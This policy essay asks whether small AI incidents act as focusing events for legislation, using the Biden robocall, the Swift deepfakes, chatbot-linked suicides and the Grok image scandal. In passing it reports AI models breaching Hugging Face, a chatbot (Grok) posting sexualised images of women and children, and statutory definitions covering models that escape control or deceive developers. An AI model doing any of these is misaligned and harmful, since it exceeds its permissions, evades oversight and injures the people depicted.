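# Small AI incidents as focusing events for AI legislation

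## Focusing events, policy windows and which AI incidents qualify

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and lawmakers to a problem at about the same time. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a legislature that has neglected an issue for years may take it up within weeks of an oil spill, an air crash or a mass shooting. Since 2023, several incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) have had political effects far larger than the damage they did. They include the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice, and the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by models that OpenAI had built. Lawmakers responded to some of these incidents with new laws and to others with bills that failed. People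 who worry about much larger dangers from AI disagree about whether such laws help or hinder their cause. Judging that disagreement requires an account of how events lead to laws, and the standard account is forty years old.

### Streams, windows and pushes

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published his account of policymaking in 1984 after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that somebody wants government to treat as problems. The policy stream contains proposed solutions, which specialists refine for years, often before anyone in power asks for them. The politics stream contains the party balance, pressure from organised interests, and elected officials' beliefs about the national mood.

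The streams of problems, solutions and politics usually stay separate, and no legislation passes. A policy window is a short period when someone can join a problem to a ready solution and favourable politics. Kingdon called this joining "coupling" and the people or groups who work at it "policy entrepreneurs". They often have a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to.

The grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska in 1989 is a clear example. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation, so proposed solutions already existed. The spill created a problem for them to address, and pictures of oiled birds on the beaches of a supposedly pristine wilderness angered the public. Environmental groups then coupled the problem to the solutions. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, the political scientist Birkland (2019) recalls from his earlier work that these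 groups testified at congressional hearings more often after the spill and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil companies' representatives testified less, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with breaking the deadlock.

A window can also open without a shock. Indicators, meaning counts or statistics such as a crime rate, sometimes worsen until officials feel they must act. But Kingdon thought indicators usually needed "a little push" from a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. It caught on without any particular incident at a hospital, because it expressed what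 people already half sensed about medical costs.

Birkland wants to drop symbols and personal experience from the definition, since researchers can't identify a specific time and place at which either happens. He still gives symbols a role, since events produce them and advocates then use them. His own 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues call the gold standard among students of disaster policy, describes what he named a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

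### What counts as an AI incident

The organisations that collect AI incidents use much looser definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that accepts reports from anyone, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The AIAAIC Repository, which collects "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms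 and automation, counts a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm.

These differences matter when using the databases to test focusing-event theory. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses (events that did little damage but showed that much greater damage was possible), which Birkland's definition would include. The AI Incident Database includes near misses and requires only an allegation. None of the three databases' definitions requires an event to be rare. All three also rely heavily on press reports, so they are unlikely to include an incident that no journalist noticed. The databases list candidate focusing events, most of which no legislator will ever hear of.

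### Birkland's criteria applied to AI

Three American cases test the definition. In November 2023 a 13-year-old died by suicide after confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion service. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* records the case, which became public through a lawsuit. In January 2024 sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread across social media and harmed one identifiable person. The same month a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, but it had no measurable effect on the result.

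The robocall and the images clearly meet the suddenness criterion, since each became national news within days. The suicide is harder to classify because, although a death is sudden, the harm alleged in such a lawsuit builds up over many conversations. DeLeo and colleagues argued that COVID-19 was not a focusing event, partly because the pandemic arrived slowly and experts had expected something like it.

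Whether an incident is rare depends on which events it is grouped with. A president's cloned voice in a primary campaign was new. The fake sexual images of January 2024 were unusual only because the victim was famous. Birkland suspects that events may stop working as focusing events once they become frequent. But repetition can also draw attention to a problem. Deaths become an indicator as they accumulate, and DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between indicators and events, because cases that accumulate within months can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does. They also cite research in which one-off events tended not to open policy windows, and experience of a problem had to accumulate first.

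The suicide meets the harm criterion outright, whatever a court may decide about its cause. The robocall meets it only through the clause about future harm. It changed no result, but anyone could imagine a better-timed call in a closer race. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, qualified under the same clause. But an event whose harm is mostly hypothetical leaves more room to argue about its meaning. Birkland notes that after Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry presented the accident to Congress as a success because the plant's layers of backup systems had worked.

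On a strict reading, harm to one celebrity is not harm to a community. The Swift images qualify because the definition includes harm that could fall on a community of interest, which could be women or everyone with photographs online. Parents of teenagers are such a community in the case of the suicide, and New Hampshire's primary voters are a community in the ordinary geographical sense. The criterion is so broad that it is hard to think of an AI incident that fails it.

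AI incidents have the most difficulty meeting the requirement that lawmakers and the public learn of the event at the same time. The 13-year-old whose case appears in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) died in November 2023. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) dates a group of new suits by families against Character.AI to September 2025. If the suit over this death was among them, nearly two years passed between the event and the news of it. Lawmakers and the public do hear of a court filing on the same day, but families and their lawyers choose when and where to file and which details to put first. Birkland reserves the term "focusing event" for events that the main actors do not control and cannot gain an advantage by planning, and he excludes protest rallies, for example. A lawsuit is closer to a rally, since it is a piece of policy entrepreneurship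 that draws on an earlier harm.

So the robocall, which did the least harm of the three, fits Birkland's definition best. The Swift images fit it loosely and look at least as much like what Kingdon calls a symbol, since they linked a famous person to something people already sensed. But a poor fit is little evidence of how much political force an event has, and Birkland deliberately chose terms that separate the two.

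### The word "potential"

He calls these events potential focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will attract. He concedes that his theory works only in retrospect, since researchers learn how focal an event was by watching what followed, and he has used a two-year period for this. This risks a circular explanation that no evidence could count against, in which the legislature acted because of a focusing event, and we know the event was focusing because the legislature acted.

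Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work Birkland cites, concluded that new civilian nuclear power in the United States was already dead for practical purposes by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Many people believe that the accident finished the American nuclear industry. A researcher who looked only at the years after the accident would make the same mistake and credit it with a decline that was already well under way.

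To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to measure the event separately from the agenda. They can record how suddenly the event came, how many people it killed or injured, what it destroyed and how many people it could have affected, all without knowing what any legislature did. They can then measure the agenda through bills introduced, witnesses called to hearings, newspaper stories and the spread of ideas on social media. DeLeo and colleagues took this approach to epidemics. They used quarterly worldwide case counts from 1995 to 2020 for COVID-19, SARS, Ebola and two strains of influenza, and estimated their effect on two separate outcomes, entries in the Congressional Record (the running record of debate in Congress) and stories in the *New York Times*. They kept the outcomes separate because a story can fill the newspapers without affecting debate in Congress. COVID-19 had a profound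 effect on both, although on their reading it was not a focusing event, so a large change in the agenda doesn't prove that a focusing event caused it.

A place on the agenda does not guarantee a law either. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events among the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often tried afterwards to widen or contain the debate. Whether a law passes depends on that struggle. DeLeo and colleagues warn that some of the laws that do pass merely give existing programmes more money.

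The choice of cases also needs care. Birkland admits that scholars tend to pick fields prone to disaster, which comes close to choosing cases by their outcome. Starting from an AI statute and tracing it back to the incident named in the sponsor's press release creates a similar problem, because it leaves out incidents that led to no legislation. Some incidents may also be too recent to judge. Under Birkland's two-year measure, the period for the January 2024 incidents ended in January 2026, but the period for the Hugging Face breach runs into 2028.

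### Incidents in AI policy before the chatbot cases

US federal strategy documents rarely mentioned AI incidents between 2016 and 2020. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 of these documents, some 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph. He classed each focusing event they mentioned as either "traditional" (such as geopolitical rivalry, technical advances and industry adoption of AI) or "transformative" (scandals, disasters and protests). Nearly 96 per cent of the events were traditional. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, while only ten mentioned a transformative one.

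The press had covered biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars, but these hardly appear in the documents Schiff studied. Neither do public warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, so officials were overlooking both speculative dangers and present harms. Schiff's method is limited because he coded alone, used a wider definition of focusing event than Birkland's, and drew his documents mainly from the executive branch. He allows that the scandals may have moved legislators or public opinion in ways that agency reports do not show. That gap is serious here because legislators write most incident-driven laws, meaning laws or rules whose sponsors tied their passage to a particular incident or series of incidents.

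In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) began with older technologies, where there is a strong pattern of accidents leading to regulation. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the British government moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department to an independent safety regulator. A chemical accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976 gave the decisive push to a European directive on dangerous substances. Lupo expected AI to follow the same path, and he compared three incident databases with the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

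Recorded incidents only partly matched the Commission's proposed rules. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 8.72 per cent of incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the highest shares, but were missing from the Commission's list of high-risk systems. The justice sector accounted for only 11 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, but the Commission proposed strict rules for it. Systems labelled as chatbots made up just 2.01 per cent of the AI Incident Database's cases, which suggests that incident counts at the time were a poor guide to later politics. Lupo thought it plausible that publicity over COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, had encouraged the Commission to list criminal risk assessment as high-risk, but he said his study could not establish how far incidents had shaped the draft. His comparison measures overlap between incidents and rules,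 which can occur even if the incidents didn't influence the rules.

### A death in Belgium

A death linked to a chatbot gave European lawmakers a reason to change the AI Act while it was still being negotiated. In late March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* published the testimony of a Belgian widow whose husband, a father of two in his thirties, had died by suicide a few weeks before. According to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*, he had become increasingly anxious about the climate and had spent six weeks in conversation with Eliza, a chatbot from an American start-up. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity, and when he shared his suicidal thoughts, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him. His widow had worried about his mental state before the conversations began, but she and his psychiatrist believed that he would still be alive without them.

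The public learned of the death late, as it did with the American lawsuit. In a Belgian press commentary translated as *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit*, a journalist explains that several newsrooms had known of the case for weeks but could not establish objectively what part the chatbot had played. The OECD's incident monitor records the death as a direct result of the chatbot's use in its entry *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023). Anyone who draws cases from such a monitor should keep the journalists' doubt in mind.

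Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, responded at once, speaking to the family and calling the death a grave precedent. La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023) reports that he set up a working group to examine the draft AI Act, including the level of risk it assigned to certain applications, and propose changes. In Kingdon's terms this was promising, because there was a problem with a human story, a minister willing to act as a policy entrepreneur, and a bill already two years into negotiation.

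Little legal response can be traced. The company began showing users who expressed suicidal thoughts a message pointing them to prevention services. A group of Belgian experts then filed two complaints under existing law, *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (2023) to the data protection authority, dated 15 April, and *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) to the economy ministry on 3 June. The June complaint cited the suicide, asked for an investigation under product-safety law, and noted that no Belgian or international standard for the safety of AI chatbots existed. Dewitte, in *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, explained that the group did not wait for the AI Act because the draft did not class companion chatbots as high-risk and enforcement would not begin before 2026. The outcome of the complaints is unclear. act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*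 mentions an investigation of a conversational mobile app, but nothing confirms that the app was Chai.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, reports that no prosecutor or relative brought a case over the death, and doubts that the final Act would have helped. The Act left chatbots outside the high-risk class and required little more than telling users that they were dealing with an AI. It does ban manipulative systems, and on one reading the ban would cover Eliza. But someone would have to show purposeful manipulation, which in the Act's special sense depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and also that the conversations caused the death of a man already in despair. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, was still calling for Europe to define liability for chatbot harms.

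The Belgian death drew quick political attention, but no known statute followed. Several explanations are possible. The victim was an adult, his family stayed anonymous, and it was a single case with no lawsuit to keep it in the news. The AI Act also sorted systems by use, and companion chatbots fitted none of its high-risk categories, so Michel had a bill at hand but no ready solution to add to it. This last explanation seems the most interesting because it concerns the policy stream rather than the event. But one case is not enough to rank these explanations, and the American teenagers' cases differ from it on most of these points at once.

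### Towards frontier law or away from it

Catastrophic risk, on which opinion is divided, is the risk that an AI system causes mass death, enormous damage or lasting loss of human control. Sidhu and colleagues illustrate the scale with an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which set its threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage. A frontier law places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models because of catastrophic risk. Examples are California's SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which borrows SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident".

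That definition covers four things: tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred; loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It does not cover a robocall or a set of fake images or, on any ordinary reading, a suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Frontier laws do not address most of the small incidents that prompt legislators to act. One view is that laws passed in response to such incidents make frontier laws more likely, because they give legislators practice, institutions and allies that they can later use to address catastrophic risk. The rival view is that they make frontier laws less likely, because they focus attention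 on the immediate harm and use up the will to act.

Research on focusing events includes cases where legislation went well beyond the event's apparent causes and cases where it left many of them unaddressed. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 carried simple weapons through lax checkpoints and entered cockpits that did not lock. Congress dealt with screening and cockpit doors, but Birkland found that the attacks also advanced many other aviation measures, such as better bomb detection and tighter controls on airport workers, most of which specialists had discussed for years. The Patriot Act also included provisions that parts of the political right had long wanted. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, commentators blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few things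 it had both the power and the votes to enact. In both cases, the proposals already in circulation and the limits on what the legislature could do explain much more of the resulting law than the event itself does.

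## Two incidents of January 2024: the New Hampshire robocall and the Taylor Swift images

The Biden robocall and the Taylor Swift images came three days apart. In both cases somebody used a cheap AI tool to imitate a famous person, and both alarmed officials in Washington within the week. A federal regulator issued a binding ruling on cloned voices 18 days after the robocall. President Trump signed a law on sexual deepfakes almost sixteen months after the Swift images, and a separate bill whose sponsors cited Swift has still not passed the House. Because the two incidents happened in the same month, under the same government and with much of the same press coverage, comparing them isolates the effect of having a solution ready fairly well.

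### The robocall

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, described the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). According to the order, a political consultant named Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8.57 am on Saturday 20 January 2024. The magician ran it through ElevenLabs's voice-cloning software and returned two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The next evening, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters in about an hour. A voice like President Biden's told them to "save your vote" for November.

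Biden was not on the ballot, and some New Hampshire Democrats were campaigning for voters to write in his name. Kramer looked up that campaign's treasurer in public filings and had the calls display her phone number, so confused voters called her back. Reporters had learned of the calls by Monday.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which is not an AI law. The Act forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call contains. Kramer could therefore have faced the same penalty if a human mimic had read the same script from the same spoofed number. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because of the gravity of the offence. It also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, which put many of the calls onto the network. Lingo settled for $1 million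 and agreed to stricter checks on its customers.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted making the calls, but a Belknap County jury acquitted him on every charge in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The defence argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay the federal fine.

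Kramer said he made the calls to show that AI needed regulating, and he compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws. If that were true, the robocall would fit Birkland's definition less well than it seems to, because Kramer would be a policy entrepreneur who had created his own incident. His conduct at the time does little to support his account. He kept quiet for weeks while the press looked for the culprit, told the magician that the call could not be traced, and came forward three days after the magician had spoken to reporters. The FCC concluded that he had meant to deceive voters. Even if he had planned to prompt regulation, the officials who responded did not know that, so the event was still sudden for them.

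### An old law for a new voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has consented. Congress wrote it with recorded sales pitches in mind and did not define either term. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) classifies a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking the words. The FCC adopted the ruling on 2 February and released it on 8 February, and it took effect immediately.

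Almost all of the groundwork for the FCC's ruling had been done before Kramer wrote his script. The FCC had opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023, suggesting that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 Act and asking for comments. A federal appeals court had remarked in 2023 that an artificial voice could include one generated by AI. On 16 January 2024, five days before the robocall, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged the FCC to adopt this reading. No commenter opposed it.

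So the robocall had little influence on the content of the ruling. It appears in a footnote, beside a news story about scammers who imitate a relative in distress. Its influence is easier to see in the commissioners' separate statements. Geoffrey Starks gave the New Hampshire call as his first example of a danger that was "no longer theoretical". Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the commission, mentioned misleading calls from candidates and also "a vile video featuring Taylor Swift", so the statements referred to both of that month's incidents, though the ruling was about telephones. The robocall most likely affected the ruling's timing and publicity. Without it, the commission might have issued the interpretation quietly in the spring instead of in early February with the press watching.

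The ruling still allows callers to use AI-generated voices if they have consent, as a law firm's commentary on JD Supra pointed out, although the FCC's press release announced that it had made such voices in robocalls illegal. The commissioners could act quickly because a ruling of this kind interprets existing law and creates no new duty. This is also a weakness, because the Supreme Court held in an unrelated case in June 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act. To write new rules for AI calls, the FCC had to publish a proposal and invite comments. That proposal, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on 10 September, more than seven months after the robocall.

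Other federal bodies did much less in response to the same incident. The Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, had been considering a petition on deceptive AI in campaign advertising since 2023. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule and said that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for a candidate applied whatever technology was used. A bipartisan group of senators had already introduced a bill to ban AI-generated content that falsely depicts federal candidates in order to influence an election, but it did not become law before the November election. The bill was as ready as the FCC's interpretation of the telephone law, but it needed a majority in both chambers.

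### Election deepfakes in the states and the courts

State legislatures moved faster than Congress. Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and Michigan, Minnesota and Washington followed in 2023. By the presidential election of November 2024, about twenty states had such a law. Some ban deceptive imitations of a candidate in the weeks before a vote, while many only require a label saying that AI has altered the material. New Hampshire chose to require a label in political advertising. Bill sponsors everywhere could now cite the robocall as a self-explanatory example, but the three laws passed in 2023 suggest that the trend had already begun.

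Another incident also contributed to California's 2024 laws. In July, Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire online, posted a mock campaign advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, and Elon Musk shared it on X, the social network he owns. Governor Gavin Newsom said that such a thing should be illegal. In September he signed two bills already moving through the legislature, one restricting deceptive election content and the other requiring large platforms to block or label it. That same month he vetoed SB 1047, a proposed law on frontier AI.

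Kohls sued at once. In October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom signed the first law, a federal judge suspended nearly all of it but kept a requirement that audio-only messages disclose their use of AI. In August 2025 the same judge ruled against both laws. He found that the restriction on content violated the First Amendment, which protects political speech even when it is false, and that the duty on platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

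In January 2025 a federal judge refused on procedural grounds to suspend Minnesota's law, which Kohls and a state legislator had challenged. The judge found that Kohls's labelled parodies probably fell outside the law and that the legislator had waited too long to sue. X then also sued over the law. These cases do not settle whether a carefully drafted ban could survive in court.

The FCC's ruling avoids most of this trouble because it depends on whether the recipient consented to the call. A regulator applying it does not need to decide whether a political message is false or whether a joke is obvious. The California legislators had to write those judgements into their law, and the judge found that the law covered satire and ordinary commentary as well as fraud.

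### The Swift images

On Wednesday 24 January, sexually explicit AI images of Swift spread across X. Reported view counts differ, possibly because reporters looked at different posts or checked at different times. One post received more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it, according to a count by The Verge quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. Agence France-Presse, in the Jamaica Observer's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024), reported 47 million views for a single image. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million views in 19 hours. Fans organised mass reporting campaigns, which some credited with getting the images removed, but other users had already copied them.

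On Friday 26 January, the White House press secretary called the spread of the Taylor Swift images alarming. On 30 January, four senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let a person depicted in a sexual deepfake sue those responsible (text in Congressional Record, 2024). Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, led the bill with Republicans Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

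Six days is very little time to draft a federal bill, but the senators had earlier work to build on. In 2022 Congress had created a right to sue over real intimate images published without consent, and the new bill extended that right to fakes. In *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, a campaign group, thanked the senators for working with it on the draft. A House bill against intimate deepfakes, from the New York Democrat Joe Morelle, had been pending since May 2023. Robertson (2024) reports in The Verge that the sponsors' summary of the new bill named Swift's case as an example. This is coupling much as Kingdon described it, with Swift's case as the occasion.

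Swift was a symbol, much like Kingdon's CAT scanner. By 2024 many people already suspected that AI tools were making sexual humiliation easy, and she gave the problem a name that legislators knew. But she represented the typical victim poorly, because she had lawyers, global press coverage and millions of fans willing to report a post, while the typical victim was unknown to journalists and made complaints that a platform could ignore for months.

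Durbin's case for the bill moved away from Swift in under five months. When he asked the Senate to pass it on 12 June 2024, his speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), did not mention her. He spoke of singers, actors and politicians in general, then of at least 22 students at a high school in his own state who had learned that deepfakes of them were circulating. One picture had been made from a photograph of two girls at their school prom. He also said that one researcher had found nine times as many pornographic deepfake videos online as five years earlier, and that monthly traffic to the top twenty deepfake sites had risen by 285 per cent in three years.

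Durbin asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, objected. She supported the bill's aim but thought it would expose online services to too many lawsuits over material their users posted. Durbin answered that the bill placed no liability on platforms and applied only to people who knew, or recklessly ignored, that the person shown had not consented. Lummis also said there was a better bill, by Ted Cruz and Klobuchar, which became the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

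### The teenagers' bill

In October 2023, three months before the Swift images, a classmate of 14-year-old Elliston Berry in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of her and several friends into nude images, then shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to have the images removed. Snapchat took them down after the office of Senator Ted Cruz of Texas intervened. Cruz later complained that it should not take a call from a senator to get such a picture removed.

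That same month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had made fake nudes of girls there. She and her mother began campaigning almost immediately, first at the school and then in Washington, where Mani supported Morelle's bill in mid-January 2024, about a week before the images of Swift appeared.

Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and both girls spoke in support of it. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not take it up before the session ended, so Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed the new version in February. First Lady Melania Trump then took up the bill, met Berry and Mani at the Capitol in March and brought Berry as a guest to the president's address to Congress. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Starts Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act*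 (2026) reports that the president signed it on 19 May 2025.

The record only partly supports the story that press accounts often tell, which begins with Swift. The girls' cases and Mani's lobbying came before the Swift images, and Cruz built his argument on a constituent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the consumer protection agency that enforces part of the Act. When it announced the start of enforcement, its chairman thanked Melania Trump and spoke about protecting children (FTC, 2026).

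The Act's main remedy, which requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, also fits Berry's case much better than Swift's. It helps a schoolgirl whose pictures have been up for months a great deal, but does almost nothing for a celebrity whose pictures spread overnight. X took down the most notorious Swift post after about 17 hours, which would have been well within the limit, and tens of millions of people had already seen it.

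Swift probably mattered in less direct ways. Her case made the subject familiar to legislators and helped Durbin's bill, the DEFIANCE Act, reach the Senate floor, where Lummis's objection publicized Cruz's alternative, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. This attention may well have brought Cruz's bill forward by some months. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would probably exist without her, since it had a sponsor with a case from his own state and the support of two articulate teenagers and, later, the president's wife. The DEFIANCE Act, however, does owe its timing to the Swift images.

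### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The Act's criminal provisions took effect when it was signed. They make it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The crime is punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child.

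The other part applies to platforms, which had a year, until 19 May 2026, to give victims a way to request removal. After a valid request, they have 48 hours to take down the image and any identical copies they know of. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the services covered as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user-generated content. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

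Enforcement has so far consisted of letters. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC reminded Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others of their obligations, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reported that, just after the deadline, the agency wrote to 12 "nudify" sites, which offer to undress people in photographs. In these letters, the FTC told the sites to comply immediately but made no formal finding that they had broken the law. The agency also planned a December 2026 event to explain the Act to librarians, which it announced in *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). No FTC lawsuit under the Act appears to have been reported by the beginning of that month. It is too early to say whether the threat of penalties has changed how quickly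 platforms act.

Civil liberties groups had opposed the removal rules while Congress was debating them, but their objections did not slow the bill much. They feared that platforms with a two-day deadline would delete material before checking it, and that people would file false requests to suppress legal material. President Trump gave them an example when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

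### Grok and the DEFIANCE Act

The next incident came about four months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act's platform duties were due to take effect. In the last days of December 2025 and the first weeks of January 2026, users of X discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a woman and ask Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company xAI, to show her in a bikini or less. Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the people in the photographs were children. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations, and X restricted the feature in stages.

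In 2024, anonymous users made the images of Swift with one company's tools and posted them on another company's site. With Grok, a single group of companies owned both the model that made the images and the platform that displayed them, a difference that matters for the law. No celebrity was at the centre of the Grok case, which drew attention mainly because of the number of victims.

The Senate responded within days, passing the DEFIANCE Act without opposition on 13 January 2026. Durbin complained on the floor that X had failed to remove such images. The Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin applauds Senate passage of his bipartisan bill* records him urging the House to follow. The House never passed that version. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page on a site that tracks what members of Congress have said about bills,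 summarises the current text. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake without consent, requested and received one, or kept one in order to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 where the image is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims would have ten years to sue. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

As of 2 December 2026, the House had still not voted on the bill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat and herself a victim of sexual deepfakes, leads it there with the Florida Republican Laurel Lee, and nearly 60 members of both parties have signed on. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a Politico report in which four people working on the legislation said Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible run for president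 in 2028. Ocasio-Cortez gave much the same explanation in TheWrap's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026). Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible, called the bill very important but offered no timetable. The four sources are anonymous and Ocasio-Cortez is an interested party, but Lee also said that she had "growing concern" over the delay and that credit for Ocasio-Cortez should not be a barrier to a vote.

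There is little evidence for the rival explanation, that someone objects to the bill's contents. Semblen lists one critic, Lummis, for her 2024 speech on the older version, and no current member of Congress as opposed. Private objections could exist, because Semblen assigns members a position only from their own words, which leaves 525 of 533 without one. The supporters it names include OpenAI, a technology policy institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that liked the bill's narrow scope.

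Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a House vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future warned in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that if the House breaks in December without voting, supporters will have to start over.

Minnesota targeted the tools themselves with a ban on "nudification" technology, which its legislators had been working on since 2025 and which became law in 2026. xAI sued in July to have the ban struck down. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned Grok's use on children's photographs but still thought xAI was right, because he considered the law hopelessly broad. His article is commentary, and the court may disagree. Still, the dispute resembles the one over California's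 election laws. In both cases, a state rushed to regulate what a tool may produce and faced a free speech challenge that the older, narrower federal statutes mostly avoid.

### Eighteen days and sixteen months

The intervals look like this, counting from 21 January 2024 for the robocall and 24 January 2024 for the Swift images.

| Incident | Measure | Date | Days from incident |
|---|---|---|---|
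| Robocall | FCC ruling on cloned voices | 8 February 2024 | 18 |
| Swift images | TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal ban | 19 May 2025 | 481 |
| Swift images | TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties | 19 May 2026 | 846 |
| Swift images | DEFIANCE Act | No House vote by 2 December 2026 | 1,043 so far |

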